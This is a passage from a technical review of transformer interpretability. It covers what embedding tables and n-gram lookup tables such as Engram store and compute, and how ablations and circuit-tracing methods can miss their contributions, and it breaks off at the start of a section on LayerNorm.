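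The embedding table turns 144 separate facts into one rule, which handles the wrap-around at 12 without an extra step. But another component still has to multiply an entry from one token's vector by an entry from the other's. The table cannot store these products in advance because each of its rows depends on only one token.

Adding the two tokens' embeddings isn't enough even for addition modulo 2. Suppose the model only sums a contribution from each token, so that the score for answer 0 minus the score for answer 1 is $D(a,b) = u(a) + v(b)$. Correct answers need $D(0,0)$ and $D(1,1)$ to be positive and $D(0,1)$ and $D(1,0)$ to be negative. But $D(0,0) + D(1,1)$ and $D(0,1) + D(1,0)$ both equal $u(0)+u(1)+v(0)+v(1)$, which can't be both positive and negative, so no embedding table works.

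The missing nonlinear step can be very simple. Squaring a sum produces a product, since $(x+y)^2 = x^2 + 2xy + y^2$, and *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) solves modular addition with a network that squares the sum of two cosines. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) uses a version that needs only squares:

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(C_1^2 - S_1^2 - C_2\right)$$

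Here $C_1$ is the sum of the two numbers' cosines, $S_1$ is the sum of their sines, and $C_2$ is the sum of the cosines of their doubled angles. A table can store the doubled angles too, so the interior only has to compute the squares. Eight ReLU units, which set negative inputs to zero, approximate a square to within 1/49 over the required range.

Trained networks use circles like these, but they can use the same circle in different algorithms. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. A network with ordinary attention learned a method called Clock, which uses attention to multiply, as in the identities above. When attention was held constant, a network learned another method, called Pizza. It averages the two vectors and needs only absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute.

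The Pizza method works poorly for opposite points, such as 9 and 3 on a clock face, because they average to zero. The network compensated by using several circles. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle left in its embedding table and 91.4% with three. Both networks have circles in their embeddings, so an analyst who looked only at the embeddings couldn't tell which method either one used.

### Training only the two ends

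In these experiments, training could adjust every part of the network. In contrast, Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, trained only the token embeddings, position embeddings and unembedding. Their two-layer transformers of width 1,024 had random attention and MLP weights, which stayed frozen during training.

The experiments used four tasks. The first was addition modulo 199, with 5% of the pairs held out for testing. In the second, needle-in-a-haystack, the input lists up to 30 markers, each followed by a value, then repeats one marker, and the model must give that marker's value. The third was adding two ten-digit numbers digit by digit, and the fourth was deciding whether a string of up to 60 parentheses balances. The table gives median test accuracy over ten runs.

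| Task | Both ends trained | Embeddings only | Unembedding only | Both ends, but random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 100% |
| Needle-in-a-haystack | 100% | 100% | 17.7% | 98.5% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 100% | 27.3% | 48.5% |
| Parenthesis balancing | 100% | 100% | 92.3% | 100% |

On the parentheses task, the trained input and output layers had 90,112 parameters and the frozen layers between them had 25.2 million, so training changed less than 0.4% of the model. Comparing the attention and MLP weights before and after training would show no change, even though the model had gone from guessing to perfect accuracy.

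Trained embeddings account for most of the accuracy on three of the tasks. Modular addition needs both trained embeddings and a trained unembedding. With only the embeddings trained, the model fitted 68.3% of its training pairs but did little better than chance on new ones, perhaps because a random unembedding has no circular structure for the model to use. Decimal addition depends heavily on trained position embeddings, presumably because the model has to line up matching digits. Some analyses leave position embeddings out of their equations, which would leave about half of the accuracy on this task unexplained.

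The method does much worse when a task requires storing many unrelated facts. Zhong and Andreas generated a random answer for each of 262,144 pairs of numbers and trained models of width 128 to memorize them. A fully trained model recalled 80.5% of the answers, while the model with a random interior recalled 4.5%. The model with a random interior had fewer trainable parameters, but it also stored less in each one, 0.41 bits compared with 2.88 bits for the fully trained model.

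Language modeling showed a similar gap. On TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, the random-interior model reached a loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 for full training. That is like choosing among 14 equally likely tokens rather than 4. Its stories were mostly grammatical but made little sense. With about 10 million trainable parameters, it did roughly as well as a fully trained model with 0.7 million. Going from two random layers to four didn't help.

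### Do the embeddings compute?

Despite the 100% scores, the embeddings can't compute the answers on their own, because a table followed by plain addition can't solve even addition modulo 2. Training changed only the embedding tables in these models, and the untrained layers did the nonlinear computation at run time.

Zhong and Andreas propose that training the embeddings confines the activations to a few directions in which the random layers already happen to carry out the task. Their results with narrower models fit this, because a narrow random network contains fewer functions that the embeddings could select. At width 16, the random-interior model scored 1.3% on modular addition, while a fully trained model of the same width scored 97.2%. When random-interior models were trained to imitate other small networks, their error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 16 to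 32.

The evidence from the activations is more mixed. In modular addition, ten directions explained 64% of the variation after the first random layer, compared with 22% in a fully trained model. In the needle task, they explained 30% with random layers and 84% with full training.

The random attention matters too. When Zhong and Andreas replaced the attention pattern with a plain running sum, accuracy was 17.7% on the needle task and 26.4% on decimal addition. With attention in place, the random-interior model developed something close to an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of a token and copies what followed it. The trained embeddings produced this pattern through random query and key matrices. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) also found induction heads in models with frozen random queries and keys, and those models were competitive at language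 modeling when their other parts were trained.

Which algorithm the random layers use for modular addition is less clear. Zhong and Andreas call it Clock-like because the score for the right answer hardly depends on how far apart the two inputs are. But the model responds almost symmetrically to its two inputs (0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect symmetry), and Zhong and colleagues treat high symmetry as evidence against Clock. Their Clock network scored 0.33 and their Pizza network 0.99.

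Random layers aren't enough for every task. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), a transformer with six frozen random layers only partly learned copying and addition, and on a cellular-automaton task its training loss stayed at the level of guessing for 50,000 steps. Frozen layers from Gemma, a pretrained Google model, did better on all three tasks.

The reverse experiment, freezing the embeddings and training everything else, also works. *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) used frozen embeddings that carried no information about meaning, and models of up to 0.5 billion parameters still learned. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) found that, under the standard way of scaling a network, wide models did about as well with a frozen embedding table as with a trained one. So when either the embeddings or the rest of the network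 is frozen, much of the learning can happen in the part that is still trained. These results don't show how learning is split between the two in ordinary training, and Zhong and Andreas leave that question open.

Ignoring the embedding table can also distort measurements of what the transformer layers represent. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) tested how well pretrained layers represent semantic roles (who did what to whom). When the layers were frozen but the token embeddings could still learn, pretrained models beat random ones by 12 to 19 points of F1, an accuracy score out of 100. When the embeddings were frozen too, except for one separator token, the lead in the two larger models was only 3 to 4 points. Much of the layers' apparent knowledge had depended on retraining the embeddings. However, a single trainable token leaves little room to adapt the model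 to the task, so the second test may understate what the layers contain.

### Number embeddings learned from text

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found circles in models trained on ordinary text. They took GPT-2 XL's embeddings for the numbers 0 to 520 and applied a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into repeating waves. Waves that repeat every 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 numbers stood out. The first separates even from odd numbers, and the last tracks the final digit.

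GPT-2 small reached 53.95% accuracy when trained from scratch to add numbers up to 260. When its layers again started from random weights but its token embeddings were pretrained and frozen, it reached 100% with each of five random seeds. This is good evidence that the embedding table contributes something the layers had trouble learning from the addition data alone. It is weaker evidence that the waves are responsible, because the pretrained embeddings also group numbers by size. Removing only the waves from the table before training would separate the two explanations.

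The layers still compute much of the answer. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 XL model to 99.74% accuracy, then removed slow or fast waves from each type of layer's output. Removing slow waves from the MLP layers lowered accuracy to 35.89%, and answers were often off by 10, 50 or 100. Removing fast waves from attention lowered it to 78.36%, with errors smaller than 6. So for 15 + 93, the MLP layers mainly place the answer near 108, and attention mainly determines the last digit.

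Later work by several of the same researchers makes the waves themselves less impressive. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same peaks in every language model and set of word embeddings they examined, and even in a count of how often each number appears in the training text.

A peak at period 10 doesn't guarantee that later layers can read off the last digit. Suppose a table represents each number from 0 to 99 by the sum of its digits. This sum rises with the last digit and drops back every ten numbers, so its Fourier transform has a peak at period 10. But 19, 28 and 91 all get the value 10, so no later layer can recover their last digits. More generally, Fu and colleagues prove that a linear readout of $n$ modulo $T$ requires power at period $T$ and its harmonics, but that no amount of this power guarantees the readout will work.

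They also trained models of about 300 million parameters on identical text and scored how well a linear readout recovered the last digit, from 0 for chance to 100 for perfect. A transformer scored 85, while an LSTM, an older type of network, scored near 0 despite having a larger peak. When they replaced every number in the text with a random one drawn from the same overall distribution, the transformer's peaks remained but its score fell to chance. The earlier transplant result still holds because it rests on accuracy rather than peaks. Fu and colleagues also report near-perfect readouts in models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters.

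Embeddings can develop such structure without training on arithmetic. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives wave-shaped embeddings for words, such as months or years, whose rate of occurring together depends only on their distance in some underlying order. When arithmetic is the only training data, tokenization makes a large difference. Fu and colleagues trained models on nine-digit addition with three digits per token, so each output token is a sum modulo 1,000, and the embeddings supported near-perfect readouts. With three-digit sums that fit in one token, nothing wraps around, and the readouts stayed near chance.

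### Prompting a random transformer

A soft prompt is a series of vectors placed before the input. The vectors act like extra rows of an embedding table, except that their designer can choose any values, including ones that match no word. Hsu and Lai (2026) prove in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that soft prompts can make an untrained network approximate a wide range of functions.

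Their network has one attention head and no MLP layer, and its weights, including those at both ends, are independent draws from normal distributions. The target function $f$ takes inputs from a smooth, bounded surface of dimension $d$, and its values can't change too abruptly, in the sense that $|f(x)-f(y)| \le L\|x-y\|^\alpha$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The designer has $n$ example inputs, drawn uniformly from the surface, with the function's values at those points plus bounded random noise that averages zero. The theorem assumes that the network is much wider than the input. For almost every draw of the weights, there is then a prompt of $n$ vectors, the same for every new input, whose average squared error is at most of order

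$$n^{-\frac{2\alpha}{2\alpha+d}}\,(\log n)^{1+3d/2}$$

The proof constructs the prompt. Each vector stores one example $x_i$ and its value $y_i$, in a form that depends on the network's random weights. Attention then compares the new input $x$ with every example and averages the values, giving nearby examples more weight:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\sum_i e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}\, y_i}{\sum_i e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}}$$

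where $h$ sets how near counts as near. As in the clock example, the vectors hold the information and a fixed nonlinear operation, here the softmax, does the rest.

The prompt can get very long. Ignoring the logarithm, with $\alpha = 1$, cutting the error tenfold takes a prompt 100 times as long for a two-dimensional surface and a million times as long for a ten-dimensional one. The theorem also doesn't imply that training would find such a prompt. In the fully random network, prompts trained by gradient descent learned nothing useful, which Hsu and Lai attribute to the enormous size of the attention scores. The theorem doesn't cover networks with several layers and normalization, or ordinary text prompts, which can only choose among existing rows.

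### Large updates to the table, but no removable memory

All of these results concern what embeddings can do when a designer assigns them a task. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary training in the Pythia family of open language models. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. For each model, they took 64 memorized passages and 64 others and estimated how a training step on each passage would change every parameter.

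The input embeddings received the largest updates of any part of the model. But a large update need not have a large effect. The influence of an update $u$ on the loss for a passage is

$$\mathcal{I} = -\|\Phi\|\,\|u\|\cos(\Phi, u)$$

where $\Phi$ measures how steeply the loss changes as the parameters move. If an embedding entry moves by 1 where the slope is 0.01, the loss changes by 0.01. If an attention weight moves by 0.05 where the slope is 2, the loss changes by 0.1, ten times as much from a move one-twentieth the size.

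Yet embeddings also dominated when Eichin and colleagues ranked parameters by influence. Setting the top-ranked parameters to zero made the model lose the memorized passages only as fast as it lost its ability to predict other text, which size alone doesn't explain. When they left the embeddings of the 1-billion-parameter model alone and zeroed its most influential internal parameters, about two in every 100,000, the model could no longer reproduce any of the memorized passages, while its loss on the other passages rose by less than 0.1. Removing a single attention head in the first layer of the same model left it able to reproduce only 6 of the 64 passages and raised its loss on other text by about 0.25. The single-head result didn't hold in models of 1.4 billion parameters or more.

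Influence describes how the loss fell during training, whereas ablation tests what the finished model depends on. They can give different results because all texts that contain a word use the same embedding row for it. An update to the row for "the" may help the model with a memorized passage and with thousands of other texts, and zeroing the row makes the model worse at all of them.

Eichin and colleagues conclude that the embedding influences are an artifact of training and not a causal part of memorization. Their test supports only the narrower claim that zeroing entries in the embedding table cannot selectively remove memorized passages. Zeroing an entry also deletes everything else it holds, which is a general problem in choosing ablations. A more direct test would replace the trained model's table with the one it would have had without training on those passages, and leave the other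 weights unchanged. The public Pythia checkpoints also lack the optimizer's internal state, so the researchers had to simulate each update without momentum, which makes the influence estimates approximate.

Other evidence also suggests that passages are stored mainly in the layers. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) trained transformers to memorize random binary sequences and found that attention heads signal which sequence is present while the MLP layers store its contents. Zhong and Andreas's 4.5% recall with trained embeddings and random layers is consistent with this. An ordinary embedding row depends on only one token, but recalling a passage requires a component that responds to a particular combination of tokens. An embedding table that uses several tokens to choose each row would not have this limitation.

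## What do n-gram lookup tables hold, and do models always use them?

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, January 2026) describes a table of this kind called Engram, designed by researchers at Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Engram stores learned vectors for short runs of tokens, known as n-grams, and adds them to the residual stream partway through the model.

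Researchers added an n-gram lookup table to a transformer to save work that an ordinary transformer repeats whenever a familiar name comes up. They reproduce an earlier experiment that put into words what a model's vector represented at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first two layers, the vector represented Wales, the country. By layer 4 it represented a royal title, and it did not represent Diana until layer 6. A table could store much of that result in advance.

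### One phrase through the table

Suppose a model is reading "Princess of Wales", with one token per word, and has reached "Wales". Engram first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space, so "Wales" and "wales" get the same number. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%. Engram then forms two keys, the pair "of wales" and the triple "princess of wales".

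A table with a row for every possible triple would need nearly $10^{15}$ rows. Engram instead uses hashing, which turns a key into a row number in a much smaller table. In a toy version, "of" is token 3 and "wales" is token 14. Multiplying them by the constants 5 and 7 gives 15 and 98. Comparing these numbers in binary and writing a 1 wherever the digits differ gives 109. If the table has 11 rows, dividing 109 by 11 leaves a remainder of 10, so the key maps to row 10.

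Unrelated phrases inevitably share rows. For example, a phrase that scrambles to 21 also leads to row 10. Engram therefore looks up each key in eight tables whose sizes are different prime numbers. In a second table with 13 rows, 109 leads to row 5 and 21 leads to row 8. Two phrases that share a row in one table will almost never share rows in all eight. "Wales" has two keys with eight tables for each, so Engram retrieves 16 rows and joins them end to end into one vector $e_t$.

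The same rows come back whether the text is a royal biography or a quiz about titles. Engram adapts them to the context with a gate $\alpha_t$, a number between 0 and 1:

$$k_t = W_K e_t, \qquad v_t = W_V e_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \sigma\left(\frac{\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_t)\cdot\mathrm{RMSNorm}(k_t)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $h_t$ is the residual stream at "Wales", $d$ is its width, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Without its learned scales, RMSNorm gives both vectors length $\sqrt{d}$, so the fraction equals $\sqrt{d}$ times the cosine of the angle between them. The gate can therefore open or close when the vectors are only slightly off perpendicular. At a width of 2,560, a cosine of 0.05 gives a gate of 0.93, and a cosine of −0.05 gives 0.07.

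The layer then adds the gated vector to the stream,

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha_t v_t$$

along with a small term that mixes in gated vectors from nearby positions. Attention and the MLP layer follow as usual. The paper's models have four parallel residual streams, which share $v_t$ but have a gate each.

The table can't identify Diana by itself because the three tokens it covers don't include her name. It can supply the usual meaning of "Princess of Wales", but attention has to bring in information from her name earlier in the text.

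Cheng and colleagues show gates opening at the ends of "Princess of Wales", "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way". However, their model computes eight gates per token, and they display only the ones that best match such phrases. They note that not every stream's gates have a readable pattern.

### What Engram-27B lost without its table

The main experiment used mixture-of-experts models, in which many smaller MLPs, called experts, replace each MLP layer, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The comparison model, MoE-27B, had 72 experts per layer. Engram-27B had 55, and the freed parameters were used for tables in layers 2 and 15 totaling 5.7 billion parameters. The two models had the same total size, computation per token and training text.

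Engram-27B scored a little higher on trivia questions (TriviaQA, 50.7% against 48.8%) and gained more on hard reasoning tasks (BBH, 55.9% against 50.9%). The larger gain on reasoning is odd if the table mainly stores facts.

To find out what the table contributed, Cheng and colleagues switched off its output in the trained model. The model kept only 29–44% of its original scores on factual benchmarks, with the lowest share on TriviaQA, but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the passage. The 93% was on C3, a Chinese multiple-choice test on which guessing alone earns some marks, so the gap between the two kinds of task is probably somewhat smaller than these percentages suggest.

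Cheng and colleagues caution that the model never ran without its table in training, so switching the table off puts the later layers in an unfamiliar state and may damage abilities that don't depend on the table's contents. They therefore interpret only the two extremes, facts and reading comprehension. The contrast between those is still informative, since a general breakdown would have hurt reading comprehension too.

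The comparison model, MoE-27B, has no table and answers 48.8% of the trivia questions, so ordinary layers can store these facts. Engram-27B answers only about 15% when its table is removed, even though it still has three quarters as many experts as MoE-27B. Adding the table raised the trivia score by less than two points but seems to have moved much of the knowledge out of the layers. The evidence for this is good, but a better test would be to briefly retrain the model without its table, on text that lacks the tested facts. Any part of the score that recovered would have been lost because removing the table disrupted the model, not because the facts were missing.

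Cheng and colleagues attribute the gain in reasoning to the table freeing the early layers for other work. They compared the two models' internal vectors using centered kernel alignment, which measures whether two sets of vectors have the same pattern of similarities. Layer 5 of Engram-27B was most similar to about layer 12 of MoE-27B. Engram-27B's intermediate vectors also came close to the final prediction in earlier layers than MoE-27B's did.

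They conclude that Engram is functionally equivalent to a deeper network, but the alignment result supports a narrower claim. They measured alignment at the last token of named entities, where the table should help most, and similar vectors needn't support the same later computation. The higher reasoning scores are consistent with extra depth but don't show that it caused the improvement.

A table also can't replace computation altogether. In smaller models of fixed size, loss was lowest when Engram's table received 20–25% of the parameters that are inactive on any one token, and loss rose again as the table's share grew.

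### Rare facts in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek has since put Engram into a large public model. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model has 552 billion parameters in its main network and 196 billion in its tables. Its version of Engram adds four-token keys and drops the mixing of nearby positions. For each token, the model reads 48 of about 768 million table rows.

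In *Let the Gate Decide* (October 2026), Chen, Li and colleagues measured what these tables do. The tables take up 203 GB, or 40% of the model's files. The model scored 52.4% on PopQA, a set of questions about people, books and other subjects, many of them obscure. Setting every row of the tables to zero lowered its score by 36.8 points. The answers were still well formed but the facts in them were wrong, so a reader who judged the model by its fluency could easily miss the loss.

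Zeroing the tables lowered the newer model's TriviaQA score from 82.8 to 68.4, so it kept 83% of its score, whereas Engram-27B kept 29%. The tables make up a similar share of the parameters in both models. A likely reason for the difference is that the newer model's main network is far larger and was trained on 45 trillion tokens rather than 262 billion, so it may have learned the better-known facts itself.

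Chen and colleagues illustrate the gate with the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", which the model correctly answers with Anthony Burgess. One stream's gate is only 0.035 at "The", but between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens that make up "Pianoplayers". The token pair "of The" looks up rows that were used about half a million times in a sample of 115 million tokens, because Engram treats "of The" and "of the" as the same key. The rows for "Pianoplayers" were used at most 15 times in that sample.

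When the researchers compressed the tables to about one bit per number, which made the rows less precise without zeroing them, the model named Ellen Gilchrist instead. Across the benchmark, this compression lowered scores by 6.24 points on the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.51 points on the most popular quarter.

Chen and colleagues found that the pattern holds beyond one question when they estimated each lookup's importance from its gates and the size of the retrieved row. Among two-token lookups in the first table layer, rows used more than 1,000 times in the sample accounted for 32% of lookups but under 4% of the importance. Rows never used in the sample accounted for 14% of lookups and 23% of the importance. An analyst who tested the tables on common phrases would see mostly small gates and might conclude that the tables hardly matter.

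The gate for a single phrase also varies with context. In the second table layer, one of the rows for "a good" had a combined squared gate of 0.0456 in "key to a good holiday" and 0.0008 in "there is a good and clear reason". So the contents of a row don't show how strongly the model will use it.

### Other models with their tables removed

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a similar component, which its designers call per-layer embedding. The model has one such layer, near the start of the network, with keys of two and three tokens. The table takes up 51 GB, or 28% of the model's files. Chen and colleagues found that zeroing it lowered the model's PopQA score from 39.6 to 26.7, a drop of about a third.

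Han, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*, ran the same kind of ablation on a third model, LongCat-Flash-Lite, using a different test procedure. Each cell gives the score with the n-gram table, then the score with every lookup returning zero. MMLU tests knowledge of many school and university subjects, GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems, and HumanEval tests programming.

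| Model | PopQA | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 44.2 → 20.9 | 88.2 → 82.2 | 96.4 → 95.8 | 97.6 → 90.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 36.3 → 26.6 | 86.8 → 85.9 | 87.6 → 83.0 | 95.7 → 94.5 |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | 26.6 → 11.8 | 80.8 → 28.5 | 90.8 → 13.0 | 68.9 → 9.1 |

The DeepSeek model loses about half its PopQA score in the test by Han and colleagues, and 70% in the test by Chen and colleagues. The size of the loss depends on the test procedure, but both groups find that this model loses far more on PopQA than on broad tests of school and university subjects. Han and colleagues also find that its arithmetic barely gets worse.

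LongCat-Flash-Lite's scores drop sharply on every test, with MMLU falling close to the 25% expected from guessing. More likely than not, this is because the later layers can't work without the signal they normally receive, an extreme form of the problem Cheng and colleagues warned about. The drop therefore doesn't show that the table contains arithmetic. Returning an average row, or the rows for a different phrase, would remove the specific content while keeping the signal closer to normal.

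### A table that Metis-1.6 hardly used

Metis-1.6 is a pair of language models that one researcher, Giulianno Vollmer, built from scratch. The larger, Logos, has 10.2 billion parameters. During pretraining on 805 billion tokens, it also had a 1.77-billion-parameter n-gram table modeled on Engram. In *Think Twice*, Vollmer (2026) reports that both models learned to close the gates on their n-gram tables almost completely.

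After pretraining, the average gate was between 0.0001 and 0.0031 at every place where the table fed into the network. Even after further training, the table's average change to a residual stream was at most 0.85% of the stream's length. Deleting the table from the finished Logos model lowered its loss only slightly, from 1.1844 to 1.1838 on 44,684 tokens of text. Vollmer removed the tables before releasing the models, which made the Logos file about 15% smaller.

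These measurements are averages, which can hide occasional use, and DeepSeek's model stores mostly rare information in its tables. A gate of 0.25 on about one token in 80 and zero on the rest would also average 0.003. Deleting the table changed the most probable next token in 2–3% of cases. A test on obscure names would detect occasional use better than average loss does. Still, a table that mattered as much as DeepSeek's would probably have had a clearer effect on these measurements.

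Vollmer gives two reasons for the closed gates, but no experiment distinguishes between them. The first is that the tables are redundant, because Metis-1.6 consists mostly of Mamba-2 layers, an alternative to attention, and these contain small filters that already combine each token with the three before it. The second is that the lookups were noisy. Each table had only about 1.73 million rows, so common and rare phrases shared rows, and the lookups may have done more harm than good.

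The argument that filters make the table redundant is weak. A filter can combine neighboring tokens, but it has no room to store a separate fact for each of millions of phrases. Attention layers can also combine neighboring tokens, and Engram-27B had an attention layer before its first table. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses its table even though it also uses Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer type that ordinarily includes such filters.

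The noise argument is more plausible, though the table's small size alone doesn't explain the result. When Cheng and colleagues added a 1.6-billion-parameter table to a 3-billion-parameter model, the model's loss fell from 1.808 to 1.768. But that model trained on only 100 billion tokens, and a network that trains for eight times as long may benefit less from a small, noisy table.

Vollmer's gate may be a better explanation. In Engram, the gate compares the context with the retrieved row. In Vollmer's formula it is

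$$g_t = \sigma\left(\frac{h_t \cdot u}{\sqrt{d}} + b\right)$$

where $u$ and $b$ are learned for each place the table feeds in and don't depend on the row. Such a gate can respond to the context but can't tell whether this particular lookup returned something useful. If many lookups are noisy, training can reduce the harm by making $b$ very negative, which closes the gate nearly everywhere. Cheng and colleagues found that removing their context-aware gate was among the three changes that hurt Engram most.

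A closing gate may also be hard to reopen. The training signal that reaches a retrieved row is proportional to $g_t$, so a gate of 0.001 passes a thousandth of the signal that a gate of 1 would. The optimizer partly offsets this by rescaling small signals, but a table that starts out useless could still get too little signal to improve. Restarting the training with Engram's gate as the only change would test this.

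The optimizer Vollmer had configured never ran, and the attention layers trained with a different one throughout. Vollmer therefore makes every conclusion about the architecture conditional on that fault. The next version, Metis-1.7, will have a table of 50 billion parameters.

Metis-1.6 isn't the only model that gained little from a table. In *FactorEngram*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reproduced Engram on ordinary transformers. The table clearly helped a model with 340 million parameters, lowering its perplexity (the number of equally likely tokens that would be as hard to predict) on Wikipedia text from 23.2 to 22.3. At 1 billion parameters, perplexity was 15.57 without the table and 15.60 with it. These models had no Mamba-2 layers, which is another reason to doubt the redundancy argument.

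A table can also help for reasons unrelated to its contents. *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) tested the design in image-generation models, where every version did worse than an ordinary model of equal size. The researchers then filled the whole table with fixed random numbers and retrained the model. Most of the module's measurable effect came from the extra gated path into the network, and little came from what the table had learned. Running the same control on a language model would show how much of Engram's benefit comes from stored facts.

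### What circuit methods would miss

With a lookup table, the sum that makes up the residual stream gains a term:

$$x^l_n = x^{l-1}_n + r^l_n + a^l_n + m^l_n$$

Here $r^l_n$ is the table's gated output, which is zero in layers without a table, and $a^l_n$ and $m^l_n$ come from attention and the MLP layer. Standard methods analyze the attention and MLP terms. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) defines a transformer's circuits as made up of attention heads and MLP computations. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) replace only MLP layers.

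Error nodes wouldn't capture the table either, because in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) they hold only the part of an MLP layer's output that the transcoder failed to reconstruct.

If we applied these methods to the question about *The Pianoplayers*, a transcoder in layer 3 might show a feature for Anthony Burgess becoming active at the end of the title. An analysis of attention heads might correctly find the head that carries the name to the end of the question. Both would describe real parts of the computation, but neither would show where the name came from. An analyst who added up all the contributions would find that they fell short of the full stream, but one who only ranked heads and features by importance might not notice that anything was missing.

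Patching the residual stream may not remove the information an Engram table supplies, because Engram computes its row numbers from the prompt's tokens, not from the stream. Suppose an analyst replaces the stream after layer 5 with one from a question about a different book. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the second table, in layer 15, will still retrieve rows for "Pianoplayers" and can add the original title's information back. The gate may close because the rows no longer fit the context, but the analyst can't assume that it will, so a clean experiment has to change the lookup along with the stream.

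The simplest repair is to give the table its own node in the graph. Treating that node as an input, like a token embedding, makes the sum complete but hides the gate, which depends on everything the model has computed up to that point. Freezing the gate works like freezing an attention pattern. The table's output then splits exactly into one term for each retrieved row:

$$r_n = \alpha_n \sum_j W_V^{(j)} e_{n,j}$$

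where $e_{n,j}$ is the row from the $j$-th table and $W_V^{(j)}$ is the part of the matrix that acts on it. The analyst can say how much each row contributed but must explain separately why the gate was open.

In some respects a lookup table is easier to inspect than an MLP layer. Anyone with the model's files can work out, without running the model, which rows it will read for a given phrase. An auditor worried about a particular chemical or person could list the relevant rows in advance, zero them and test what information the model has lost. Some phrases share rows, though, so zeroing a row for one phrase can also disturb others. Yang and colleagues' design might make the contents easier to interpret, since it builds each phrase's vector from a few directions that all phrases share, much like the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. However, they designed it to improve performance, and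 someone would still have to work out what the directions mean.

Newer designs may lose the advantage of predictable lookups. *Lngram* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) turns the residual stream into short binary codes and uses runs of those codes as keys. The paper's 2-billion-parameter model scored 1.4 points higher on average than one without a table. But the same phrase can retrieve different rows in different contexts, and explaining a lookup means explaining the computation that produced the code.

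### Tables that change during use

An audit of a table normally assumes that its rows stay as training left them. Wu (2026), in *Delta N-gram*, describes a way to write to the table of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next while the model is in use. The original table $T^0$ stays fixed, and the model reads $T^0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a patch that is zero everywhere except in rows the system has written to. A small network with 4.1 million parameters reads new text and proposes a target vector $v$ and a strength $\beta$ between 0 and 1 for each row the text addresses. For a single write, the rule is

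$$\Delta_j \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,\Delta_j + \beta v$$

so a strength of 0.25 moves the patch a quarter of the way to its target. Writing needs no further training of the model, and clearing the patch restores the original exactly.

The method works only modestly so far. On 64 news events, a patch written from earlier text about an event lowered the loss on the text's continuation by 0.068 per token compared with an empty patch. It beat a patch from an unrelated document by only 0.024, so about two thirds of the benefit didn't depend on using the right text. In a small prototype trained to answer questions, the patch kept all 16 facts after a second round of writing. It didn't help when Wu paraphrased the questions, as you would expect from a memory whose keys are exact runs of tokens.

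Others have edited such tables. Wu cites EngramEdit, which writes facts into the n-gram embeddings of LongCat-Flash-Lite, and ENGRAFT, which adjusts rows in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and keeps the changes as a removable layer.

With any of these methods, two copies of a model can have identical attention and MLP weights but store different information. An audit of the released files covers only $T^0$, so an auditor of a running system also needs the current patch, which may differ for every user. Stores outside the weights pose a similar problem, but here the new information enters through a component the model already had.

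The patch does at least record where the changes are. After a long series of writes, Wu found that the model's internal vectors had shifted on unrelated mathematics problems, and traced most of the shift to eight rows for pairs of formatting tokens that every example had used. The patches to those rows had grown to between 4 and 12 times the size of the original rows. Zeroing them removed over 98% of the shift in the layer that reads the table, but it also removed the improvement in prediction that the patches had brought on the same problems.

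## What does normalization compute?

Normalization has almost no room to store facts. GPT-2 small has 25 LayerNorm steps, two in each of its 12 layers and one before the unembedding. Their learned scales and shifts add up to 38,400 numbers, about 0.03% of the model's parameters. Any hidden computation must therefore come from the operation itself, especially from dividing each vector by the standard deviation of its entries. Researchers introduced LayerNorm to stabilize training, and *Re-Examining LayerNorm* (Winsor, 2022) describes it as a nonlinearity that people often overlook because they don't expect it to do anything else.

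### Why the division doesn't fold into the weights

In the LayerNorm formula,

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma(x)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

only the division resists merging into the matrix $W$ and bias $b$ that read the result. For a vector with $d$ entries, subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by a fixed matrix, $C = I - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top/d$, and scaling by $\gamma$ is the same as multiplying by a matrix with $\gamma$ on its diagonal. So

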